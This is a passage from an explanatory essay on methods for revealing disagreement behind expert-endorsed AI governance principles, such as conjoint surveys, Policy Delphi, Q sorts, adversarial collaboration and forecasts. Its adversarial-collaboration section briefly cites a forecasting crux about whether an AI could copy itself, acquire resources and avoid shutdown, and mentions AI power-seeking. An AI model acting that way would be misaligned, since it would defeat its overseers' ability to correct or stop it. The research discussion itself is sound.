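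One person's ten choices tend to resemble one another, so they are less informative than choices by ten people. *What Catches the Eye?* (2026), a conjoint study of infographics, gives a standard adjustment. If N is the total number of choices, m the number per person and ρ the similarity of one person's choices:

Effective number of choices = N ÷ [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

With the study's value of 0.05 for ρ, the experts' 500 choices carry as much information as 500 ÷ 1.45, or about 345, independent choices. The standard error of an AMCE for a feature with two options is then roughly √(0.5/345), or 3.8 percentage points. The next table shows the smallest true effect that the survey would have an 80 percent chance of detecting.

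| What the researchers want to know | Smallest effect they could reliably detect |
|---|---|
| Average effect of one feature | 11 points |
| The same, if ρ is 0.2 | 15 points |
| Whether the effect differs between 25 lab staff and 25 others | 21 points |
| Whether the effect depends on another feature, such as who pays | 21 points |

Experts probably have firmer opinions about audits than the public has about infographics, so the second row may be more realistic than the first. A survey of 50 experts could show that the power to block releases matters a great deal to them, but not that a start in 2028 is 3 points more popular than one in 2027, or that lab staff mind blocking slightly more than academics do. *What Catches the Eye?* recommends 300 to 400 respondents for detecting a 10-point interaction between features, and more than 800 for differences between subgroups. Because samples are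 so often too small, *Identifying Subgroup and Context Effects in Conjoint Experiments* (2025) compares statistical methods for finding such differences, but no method can fully make up for having 50 respondents instead of 800.

Small but statistically significant effects also warrant suspicion. Simulations in *Subjects, Trials, and Levels* show that a significant estimated effect of under 3 points is especially likely to be wrong in size, or even direction, when the experiment's effective sample is below 3,000.

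Ten choices are also too few to identify one person's views. About five of an expert's ten pairs would differ on blocking. An expert who ignored blocking would still have a one in sixteen chance of choosing the same side all five times, so if all 50 experts ignored it, about three would look like firm supporters or opponents by luck.

People also choose carelessly, or struggle to compare so many features. *Correcting Measurement Error Bias in Conjoint Survey Experiments* reports that when researchers repeated eight prominent studies, much of the variation in answers was effectively random. If people accidentally pick the proposal they like less 20 percent of the time, a true effect of 20 points shrinks to 12. Researchers can roughly estimate how often this happens by repeating one pair later in the survey with the sides swapped.

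### What conjoint studies of AI principles found

Kieslich, Keller and Starke (2021) warned in *AI-Ethics by Design* that asking people to approve principles one at a time would probably produce high scores for all of them. They instead described a tax fraud detection system to 1,099 German internet users, who each rated eight designs for it from 1 to 7. Ticks and crosses showed which of seven properties each design had: explainability, fairness, security, accountability, accuracy, privacy and machine autonomy (no human supervision).

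On average, every property raised the rating. Accountability added the most (0.80 points), machine autonomy the least (0.32), and the other five between 0.57 and 0.66. But the researchers found five quite different groups when they sorted people by how much weight each person gave the properties, so the similar averages don't show broad agreement that everything matters about equally.

| Group | Share of people | What raised their ratings | Mean rating of one design |
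|---|---|---|---|
| Ethically concerned | 31% | all seven properties | 6.34 |
| Indifferent | 24% | nothing very much | 4.40 |
| Safety concerned | 15% | privacy, security, accountability | 6.14 |
| Fairness concerned | 15% | fairness, accuracy, accountability | 6.05 |
| Human in the loop | 14% | human supervision | 2.82 |

The last column shows how the groups rated a single design, evidently the one with all seven ticks. Three groups liked it very much. The people who wanted a human in the loop disliked it, although the overall average suggested that the public mildly prefers a system with no human supervision.

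The boundaries between the groups are less certain than they look in the table. The statistical method suggested either five or eleven groups, and Kieslich and colleagues chose five because they were easier to interpret. They also calculated eight numbers for each person, seven weights and a starting level, from only eight ratings, so any careless rating directly affected that person's weights. They left out 104 people who had rated every design the same, so the indifferent group is probably larger than 24 percent.

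Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, found disagreement behind a principle with even wider appeal. They surveyed 14,239 people in seven countries in December 2025, and respondents in every country agreed, on average, that AI requires regulation. Respondents then chose one proposal from each of nine pairs. The proposals varied in whether the rules would promote safety or innovation, whether governments or technology firms would write them, and whether they would be national or international.

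| Country | Who should write the rules? | At what level? |
|---|---|---|
| Brazil | firms (slightly) | international |
| China | governments | national |
| Germany | governments | international |
| India | no clear preference | international |
| South Africa | no clear preference | international |
| United Kingdom | governments | international |
| United States | governments | no clear preference |

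Safety was more popular than innovation overall, with an average marginal component effect of about 12 percentage points. But the two proposals in a pair had the same aim 43 percent of the time. After adjusting for this, the estimate is that people chose safety over innovation roughly 60 percent of the time when the two competed, and innovation about 40 percent.

Some choices had little to do with the proposals. People picked the first proposal in a pair 56 percent of the time, and about 39 percent of respondents failed a demanding attention check. Random assignment kept the preference for the first proposal from favouring any feature, and excluding those who failed the check barely changed the results.

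The features were still fairly vague. A proposal to "strengthen people's safety against AI harms" would not pass the clairvoyant test, and respondents in Brazil and Germany may have imagined different harms. Lundgren and Tallberg tried to reduce this problem by describing specific risks and benefits before each set of choices, but randomly varying the features doesn't make their wording clearer.

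### Does "strongly agree" mean the same to everyone?

Chinese respondents rated all the proposals higher than people in other countries. Lundgren and Tallberg think this reflects how Chinese respondents use rating scales rather than greater enthusiasm, which is one reason they relied mainly on choices rather than ratings. Researchers who need ratings can check for such differences with anchoring vignettes, which are short descriptions of fictional people that respondents rate on the same scale they use for themselves.

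The political scientist Gary King and colleagues introduced the method in 2004. People in China had reported having more say in their government than people in Mexico did, even though Mexican voters had recently voted out a party that had ruled for 71 years. When the researchers compared each person's self-rating with that person's ratings of fictional citizens, who were the same in both countries, the order reversed.

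A survey on audits could describe three fictional experts. Ana supports audits only if they cause no delay, Ben would accept a month's delay before each release, and Chloe would accept six months. Respondents would rate how strongly each expert agrees that labs should commission audits, then rate their own agreement.

Suppose Priya answers "somewhat agree" for both herself and Ben, while Jonas answers "strongly agree" for both. Their own answers differ, but each gave Ben the same answer as themselves, so they may want the same thing. If Jonas also answers "strongly agree" for Chloe, he might accept any delay of a month or more, because the scale has no higher answer that would separate these views. This would happen often with a statement that 43 of 51 experts strongly support.

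The method works only if people judge the fictional experts by the standard they apply to themselves and all understand the descriptions in the same way. Someone who puts Ana above Chloe has probably misread a description or thinks agreement has nothing to do with accepting delays. The researchers should find out which before averaging that person's answer with the rest. In the AGI survey, vignettes could have helped researchers tell whether lab staff supported the practices more than academics did or were just more willing to say "strongly".

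### Asking for a forbidden case

The simplest check is to ask people what they think they have endorsed. Researchers could ask respondents to put the audit statement in their own words, or to name something a lab might do that the statement would forbid. One endorser might say a lab couldn't release a model that only its own staff had tested, while another might say it couldn't release a model that had failed an outside test. The second person thinks an audit includes the power to block a release, but the first may not think so.

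Asking endorsers to name something a principle forbids usually reveals more than asking them to restate it, because they can restate it by swapping in synonyms. For example, "AI should respect what humanity cares about" adds nothing to "AI should align with human values." If most endorsers can't think of anything a principle would forbid, a regulator can learn very little from their support.

Researchers could ask each respondent these questions about two or three random statements, which would add only a few minutes. Two people who haven't seen the respondents' ratings could then sort the replies independently. With 50 experts, the researchers could also send the five most common cases back to everyone and ask whether the principle forbids each one. This would show how far people agree on the principle's meaning without a sample of hundreds.

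A blank reply is weak evidence, because the expert may have been in a hurry, or may understand the principle but struggle to invent an example on the spot. Offering a few cases to choose from would be fairer.

### What specific questions cost

Asking about specifics requires many more questions. An audit rule with five details and three options for each has 243 possible versions. Writing just six versions of each of the AGI survey's 50 statements would produce 300 statements. At fifteen seconds each, they would take an hour and a quarter to answer, and longer statements would take more time. If each expert saw only one version of each statement, the survey would be no longer than before, but each version would get a sixth of the answers. The respondents also suggested 50 further practices that the survey had left out.

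Vickers and colleagues kept their survey to ten seconds partly because experts are busy and receive many surveys, and only 0.3 percent of the scientists opted out of further ones. Researchers can't expect so few to opt out if they send conjoint tasks every month. They could use short ratings to identify the two or three principles that a legislator is about to act on, and reserve detailed questions for those.

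Specific numbers can also make experts' views look more precise than they are. If 62 percent support a 30-day audit, a journalist may report that experts want 30 days, although most of them might have given the same answer about 20 or 60. Asking half of the respondents about one number and half about another would show whether the number affected their answers.

James Ladyman, a philosopher of science at the University of Bristol, objects more broadly to polling scientists. He told Coda Story that when a scientific institution wants to take a position, it usually asks a subcommittee to investigate and write a report rather than polling its members. A committee can give reasons that a percentage leaves out, such as why a 30-day audit would be too short for some models. But the committee's report can hide how many of its members disagreed, so surveying them would be useful even to someone who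 prefers reports.

Detailed questions can also make a slight disagreement look like a large one. Suppose two experts would both accept an auditor picked by either the lab or the government, but one slightly prefers the lab and the other the government. If asked to choose, they look like opponents. A survey can avoid this by also asking, for each detail, whether the expert would still support the rule if that detail went the other way. If both say yes, the drafter can pick either option and move on to the details on which someone says no.

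## Methods that trace disagreement to its sources

A survey can show that experts disagree about whether auditors should be able to block a release, but two people may oppose that power for unrelated reasons. Finding the reasons usually takes more than one answer from each person. In some methods, experts exchange arguments; in some, they sort many statements at once; and in others, opponents work out together what would change their minds.

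### The Policy Delphi

Conventional Delphi studies send experts' ratings back to them, usually in the hope that the ratings will converge. Murray Turoff introduced the Policy Delphi in 1969 for questions where a decision-maker needs to see the disagreement, and published the design in 1970. He thought a policy issue has informed advocates and referees but no experts. An analyst can estimate what a policy would do, but people who accept the estimate may still disagree about whether to adopt the policy.

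Turoff expected ten to fifty people to take part anonymously, and then a small committee would use the results to draft a policy. The table applies his six steps to outside audits.

| Step | Question for the panel | Possible result |
|---|---|---|
| Formulate the issue | What has to be decided? | whether a bad audit should stop a release |
| Collect the options | What could be done? | the auditor decides, a regulator decides, or the lab decides and publishes the audit |
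| Take initial positions | How desirable and how feasible is each option? | many find the regulator's veto desirable but not feasible |
| Ask for reasons | What facts or assumptions support your position? | "Regulators can't hire enough people who understand the models" |
| Rate the reasons | How important is this reason, and how confident are you that it is true? | most call it very important, but few are sure of it |
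| Rate the options again | What do you think now? | some people move, and the rest can say why they haven't |

Doing these steps separately would take about five rounds. Most organisers need only three or four because they write out the obvious issues and options themselves and ask for reasons in the first round. The panel can still add options and propose new wordings. Organisers treat each new wording as a new item because votes on policy are very sensitive to wording.

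Turoff's scales have four answers and no midpoint, because he wanted people to think until they could take a side. Anyone who can't may answer "no judgment". Asking experts how important an argument is, and separately how confident they are in it, reveals more than asking whether they agree with it. An expert may be sure that audits don't leak trade secrets and still rate the claim that they do as important, because companies that believe it will fight a rule requiring audits.

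According to Turoff, people with strong views often assume at first that their opponents haven't understood the problem and that a few short comments will put them right. They realise only in the third round that the other side has answered and still disagrees, and they then start to argue more carefully. A panel can also begin in agreement and end in disagreement, if its members discover that the issue is more complicated than they thought. That would be a failure in a conventional Delphi study, but very useful to a group about to publish a vague principle.

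To find the items that divide groups most, the organisers can use a measure that Jerry Schneider proposed for Policy Delphis. For each item, they take the absolute difference between the average ratings of every pair of groups and add up the results.

Polarisation = |mean of A − mean of B| + |mean of A − mean of C| + |mean of B − mean of C|

In the 2023 AGI survey, lab staff, academics and civil society gave third-party audits mean ratings of 1.80, 1.82 and 1.82. Polarisation, the sum of the absolute differences between each pair of means, was therefore 0.04. For notifying governments before deployment, the means were 0.55, 1.45 and 1.00, so polarisation was 1.80. With so few respondents, some of that difference could be due to chance, but it would be sensible to send the notification item back to them and ask for their reasons.

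### Twenty-nine experts on European AI rules

Ojanen, Anttila and colleagues (2025), in *Governing rapid technological change*, report a two-round Policy Delphi on AI governance in Europe. In April 2024 they invited 203 people from universities, think tanks, companies and EU institutions. Twenty-two answered the first round and 19 the second. Twelve answered both, so 29 experts took part in total.

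In the first round, the experts rated how likely and how desirable each of eight statements about the future was. They could explain each rating in writing. The table shows three of the statements.

| Statement | Likely or very likely | Desirable or very desirable |
|---|---|---|
| In the next ten years AI will develop too fast for governments to keep up | 81% | 0% |
| Robust global governance of AI will exist by the end of the decade | 28% | 86% |
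| The EU's approach will hinder innovation and drive companies and workers elsewhere | 19% | 5% |

Ojanen and colleagues call the pattern in the first two rows a "desirability-probability gap". The experts also considered new forms of citizen participation, such as citizen panels, highly desirable but much less likely. A single question about whether the EU should set up citizen panels would probably have produced high agreement, and readers might have concluded that the EU was likely to create them.

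In the AGI survey, a second rating of this kind would have shown how many respondents thought the least popular practice, notifying other labs before a deployment, could not be done.

Probability differs from feasibility, though. One expert may think the EU could easily set up citizen panels but that no politician will bother. Another may think politicians want them but nobody knows how to make them work. Both would rate the panels as desirable and unlikely, and only their comments, or Turoff's separate feasibility scale, could show the difference.

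The comments also showed differences that were not visible in the scores. The experts gave similar ratings to the risks that AI would pose over the next two decades, averaging just under 4 on a scale from 1 to 5. But some were thinking of harms to society in the near and medium term, and others of threats to human existence. Similarly, one respondent criticised the definitions in the EU's AI Act as "too broad and ambiguous", while others thought their breadth would help the law to last.

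The researchers also asked experts in the first round to rank issues by importance. Respondents complained that this was difficult and that many options were equally important, so the researchers dropped ranking from the second round. People no longer had to invent an order they didn't believe in, but the study lost a test of their priorities. Citizen participation had come last in one of the rankings, even though several people praised it in their comments. Ojanen and colleagues suggest that doubts about feasibility may have lowered its rank. Letting people declare ties, or pick only the most and least important of four items, might have kept some information about priorities while annoying respondents less.

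The study omitted part of Turoff's procedure. The researchers mentioned general findings from the first round in the second, but didn't return the full results or ask people to reconsider their answers, partly because seven of the 19 respondents were new. As a result, the experts didn't systematically rate one another's reasons. We know what they thought and some of their reasons, but not which arguments would have held up after others responded.

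Only two people from industry answered the first round, and one answered the second. In the second round, 80 percent of the panel disagreed that the EU should continue to rely on industry self-regulation. If that was 15 of 19 respondents, adding eight people from industry who all favoured self-regulation would have lowered the figure to 15 of 27, or 56 percent. The researchers acknowledge that the panel's make-up may have increased its faith in formal regulation. They are less worried about their main finding, that the AI Act's future depends more on enforcement than on technical drafting, because companies want legal certainty too. That seems plausible, but companies may want certainty without wanting a well-funded enforcer.

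The missing companies affect the arguments collected as well as the percentages. A Policy Delphi is supposed to collect the strongest case for each option, and one industry respondent can't be expected to make the whole case for self-regulation or answer all its critics.

### Sorting statements, and then people

Researchers use Q methodology, which the psychologist William Stephenson introduced in 1935, to find groups of people who see a whole subject in a similar way. They collect statements, often 30 to 60, that cover the range of opinion. Each participant then places all the statements on a grid whose columns run from "least important to me" to "most important to me". Each column has a fixed number of spaces, with most of them in the middle columns, so participants can't rate everything as most important.

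In Q methodology, the researchers then calculate how closely each person's arrangement matches every other person's. They use factor analysis, a statistical method that explains many correlations with a few underlying patterns, to find groups of people with similar arrangements. Ordinary surveys use the same method to find groups of related questions.

Suppose four experts strongly agree with all seven of the principles below. A survey would report 100 percent agreement and the highest possible mean for each one. Now the experts have to sort the principles into a grid with one space at +2, two at +1, one at 0, two at −1 and one at −2.

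| AI companies should… | Ingrid | Omar | Lucia | Wei |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| protect their models from theft | +2 | +1 | −1 | −2 |
| test models for dangerous capabilities | +1 | +2 | −1 | −1 |
| be ready to pause development | +1 | +1 | −2 | −1 |
| document how they train models | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| prevent unfair discrimination | −1 | −1 | +2 | +1 |
| let people appeal against AI decisions | −1 | −2 | +1 | +2 |
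| tell people when AI makes a decision about them | −2 | −1 | +1 | +1 |

Every column adds up to zero, and its squares add up to 12. The correlation between two people is therefore easy to work out.

Correlation = (sum of the products of their two scores on each statement) ÷ 12

The products for Ingrid and Omar are 2, 2, 1, 0, 1, 2 and 2, which add up to 10, so their correlation is 10 ÷ 12, or 0.83. Lucia and Wei also have a correlation of 0.83. The correlation between Ingrid and Lucia is −0.83, and the other pairs that cross between the camps have correlations of −0.83 or lower. A single factor accounts for about 90 percent of the variation in the sorts, with Ingrid and Omar at one end and Lucia and Wei at the other. In a real study with dozens of statements, the camps are rarely exact opposites, and each usually has its own factor.

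Wei supports protecting models from theft, and the score of −2 means only that Wei would do the other six things first. If the four experts published all seven principles, they would agree on every one, but they would disagree about which to choose if a company could act on only three.

Field found the "tool" and "agent" outlooks among AI experts by correlating statements, not people. The experts themselves may also divide this way. On a scale from 1 to 5, those who wanted AGI soon averaged 3.4 for the belief that we can always turn off a misbehaving AI, while those who would never build AGI averaged 1.8. But these averages don't show how many individuals hold either outlook as a whole.

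Field's method also depends on people giving different answers. If everyone strongly agrees with a statement, its correlation with any other statement can't be calculated. A Q sort would still show differences among the experts. The interviews behind Field's nine statements could supply 40 statements for a Q study.

Q studies often need only a few dozen participants, because researchers choose people likely to hold different views and don't try to estimate how common each view is. Finding 12 people in one camp and 8 in another doesn't mean that 60 percent of the field belongs to the first. Because the grid forces choices, it can also exaggerate small differences. Two people who both put "test models for dangerous capabilities" at the top may have different tests in mind, so researchers normally interview participants about the statements they placed at either end of the grid.

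### Asking opponents to find the crux

In an adversarial collaboration, people with opposing views agree in advance on what evidence would shift each person's view. Often a neutral moderator makes sure that each side can describe the other's view fairly. The participants look for a crux, a claim that would change their view of the larger question if they changed their minds about it.

*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes a collaboration of this kind that the Forecasting Research Institute ran in April and May 2023. Eleven participants were sceptical that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, and eleven were concerned that it would. Nine of the sceptics were "superforecasters", people with a record of unusually accurate predictions. Most of the concerned group did research on AI safety or related questions. The project defined an existential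 catastrophe as human extinction, or a collapse lasting at least a million years in which the population stays below 1 million or the world economy stays below $1 trillion a year.

The participants read, debated online and met in pairs on video calls, where each had to summarise the other's position. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

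| Median answer | Sceptics | Concerned |
|---|---|---|
| AI causes an existential catastrophe by 2100 (at the start) | 0.10% | 25% |
| AI causes an existential catastrophe by 2100 (at the end) | 0.12% | 20% |
| AI kills more than 60% of people within five years, before 2100 | 1% | 32% |
| AI outperforms humans at over 95% of economically relevant cognitive work by 2100 | 90% | 88% |
| AI causes at least one of several very bad outcomes in the next 1,000 years | 30% | 40% |
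| Year when AI displaces humans as the main force shaping the future | 2450 | 2045 |

Eight weeks of argument hardly changed the sceptics' median. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates, but three of them said the reason was how governments and the public had reacted to AI, not anything a sceptic had told them. Both groups could summarise the other side's arguments well, so ignorance of those arguments doesn't seem to explain much of the gap.

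The groups and moderators came up with about 250 possible cruxes, nearly all questions that would have an answer by 2030. Participants gave quick forecasts on 33 and spent about an hour on each of the best four. For every question, they estimated the chance that the answer would be yes and the chance of catastrophe if it was.

Rosenberg and colleagues illustrate a fairly good crux with a participant who puts the chance of catastrophe at 25 percent. She thinks there is a 20 percent chance that the answer to the crux question will be yes. A yes would lower her estimate to 6.2 percent, and a no would raise it to 29.7 percent. These numbers are consistent, because 0.2 × 6.2 + 0.8 × 29.7 = 25. On average, learning the answer would move her estimate by 0.2 × 18.8 + 0.8 × 4.7, or about 7.5 percentage points.

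One of the best cruxes for reducing disagreement between the groups was whether METR or a similar model-evaluation group would find by 2030 that an AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. Sceptics generally distrusted theoretical arguments but said a demonstration would worry them. Several more years of progress without such a finding would reassure the concerned group. Yet for the median pair of opponents, learning the answer would narrow the gap only from 22.7 points to about 21.5 on average, or by roughly 5 percent.

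### Why the best crux closed so little of the gap

A question can matter a great deal to two people even if answering it would not bring their views closer. For example, Nadia might put the chance of catastrophe at 25 percent and Felix at 1 percent, and they might consider whether some dangerous ability will appear by 2030.

| | Chance that it appears | Catastrophe if it does | Catastrophe if it doesn't |
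|---|---|---|---|
| Nadia | 60% | 33% | 13% |
| Felix | 10% | 5.5% | 0.5% |

The gap between them grows from 24 to 27.5 points if the ability appears and falls to 12.5 if it doesn't. An observer who puts the chance of it appearing at 35 percent, midway between their estimates, would expect a gap of 0.35 × 27.5 + 0.65 × 12.5, or about 18 points.

But if Nadia and Felix had agreed on the chance that the ability would appear, the expected gap between their estimates would have stayed at 24, however much the answer would change each estimate. This assumes Nadia would remain the more worried of the two either way. Their estimates already average over the possible answers, so a question can be expected to bring them closer only if they disagree about how likely each answer is.

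That helps to explain the small effect. In a larger tournament the institute ran in 2022, AI experts and superforecasters often agreed about the next few years and still disagreed about extinction. Rosenberg and colleagues also found that different evidence would change each group's estimates. The concerned participants' best cruxes were mostly about alignment research, and the sceptics' were about lethal technologies and AI systems seeking power. Progress on many AI capabilities mattered little to either group's estimates, as did near-term economic effects, though people often argue about both.

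Some of the disagreement was about more than AI. The sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned group started from the fact that many large mammals died out after humans arrived. No event before 2030 is likely to settle which starting point is better.

The table's last two rows suggest that the groups agree more about what could eventually happen than about when. Both could honestly sign a statement that advanced AI may one day do grave harm. Several sceptics might also support the same policies as their opponents, despite disagreeing about the probability of harm. One called a 1 percent risk high, and another thought that a 1 percent chance of 60 percent of humanity dying warranted the same response as a 25 percent chance.

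The project can't show how AI experts in general divide, because the organisers picked people who disagreed strongly. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the work, recommended many of the concerned participants. The 5 percent figure applies only to the questions the groups thought of, and someone may yet find a better one.

Scientists who have tried the method elsewhere report mixed results. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, about 34 percent said that they or their opponent had changed their beliefs, 24 percent said that nobody had, and 41 percent gave more complicated answers. Some had learned when their own theory held and when their opponent's did. *The role of active inference in conscious awareness*, part of an adversarial collaboration on theories of consciousness, warns that researchers who look for tests on which every theory makes a prediction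 can end up with peripheral ones. Questions that must have an answer by 2030 may likewise be peripheral to a dispute about 2100.

### Putting dates on a shared phrase

Forecasts are useful even to people who aren't looking for a crux, because a specific date and criterion can reveal disagreements and mistakes that a vague phrase would hide. Almost anyone in the 2022 tournament could have agreed that AI was making rapid progress in mathematics. But when the institute asked when an AI would first win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the experts' forecast was 2030 and the superforecasters' was 2035. AI systems reached a gold-medal score in July 2025, years earlier than either group had forecast.

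One result doesn't show whether to believe the experts or the superforecasters about extinction. In the same tournament, the median expert put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 3 percent, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38 percent. Nobody can score those forecasts for decades, and most evidence on how well people forecast comes from questions about the next two years.

The economists who signed *We Must Act Now* could try the method on its warning of large-scale job losses. They could each estimate the probability that the official employment rate of Americans aged 20 to 24 will be at least five percentage points lower in December 2030 than in December 2026. If one signatory says 5 percent and another says 60, they signed the same warning with very different expectations. If both say 30 percent, they may still disagree about what would cause the drop, so they would need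 a second question about the occupations most exposed to AI.

*Why They Disagree*, a working paper about AI debates on Lex Fridman's podcast, sorts the premises behind people's positions into definitional, factual, causal and moral ones. Writing a forecasting question forces people to settle definitions. Their forecasts then reveal differences over facts and, if the questions are conditional, over causes, but people whose forecasts all match can still disagree on moral premises.

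Suppose two experts both predict that compulsory audits will delay each new model by three months and prevent one serious accident in ten years. One thinks preventing the accident is well worth the delay, while the other is more concerned about patients who would wait three months longer for a better diagnostic system. More forecasting won't resolve their disagreement, because their predictions already match. Even the question about AI displacing humans leaves room for this kind of disagreement, since Rosenberg and colleagues note that not all of their participants would necessarily have considered displacement a bad outcome.

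### Choosing and combining the methods

The methods test different layers of agreement, so a group can pass one of them easily and fail another.

| Method | Layer it tests best | Experts needed | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy Delphi | application and reasons | 10 to 50 | a side is missing, or nobody has to answer the other side's reasons |
| Q methodology | priority | a few dozen, chosen for variety | people rank the same words highly but mean different things by them |
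| Adversarial collaboration | reasons | as few as two, with a lot of time | the dispute rests on values, broad outlook or events far in the future |
| Dated forecasts | meaning, and reasons that concern facts | two to reveal a difference, dozens to compare groups | people expect the same future but value it differently |

A group about to publish a principle doesn't have eight weeks for each. Forty people who want to call for outside audits could use a shortened combination:

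1. Before any discussion, everyone privately names something the principle would forbid and rates it for desirability and feasibility. If most people name similar cases, the group probably shares a reading. If they don't, it should fix the wording or list the readings before it goes on.
2. Everyone sorts the principle along with about 20 others that compete with it for money, time or attention. The organisers look for camps and check that each has someone willing to argue for it. If an obvious side is absent, such as the companies that would have to pay, they invite some of its members.
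3. The organisers circulate the main reasons for and against without names, marking each as a matter of definition, fact, cause or value. Everyone rates how important each reason is and how confident they are in it, then rates the principle again.
4. One person from each camp meets with a moderator to write two or three dated questions on the disputed facts and causes. Everyone forecasts the answers, both with and without the rule where that makes sense.
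5. The group publishes the principle with the number who support each reading, the main reasons for disagreement and the forecasts. It sets a date to look at them again.

This would take each member perhaps three hours, and the two negotiators longer. The published note could be short. It might report that 38 of 40 members want outside audits, that 21 of those 38 would let a failed audit block a release, and that most of the other 17 doubt the tests are good enough. It could add that the group will vote again in January 2028, once it knows how many serious flaws auditors found that company staff had missed.

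A regulator could do more with such a note than with the figure of 38 out of 40, because it shows that the dispute is about the power to block releases and that better tests are most likely to change the 17 members' minds. Some members may object that the note weakens the message, and with journalists it probably would. If the group can't agree on a single forbidden case in the first step, it still has time to publish something narrower.
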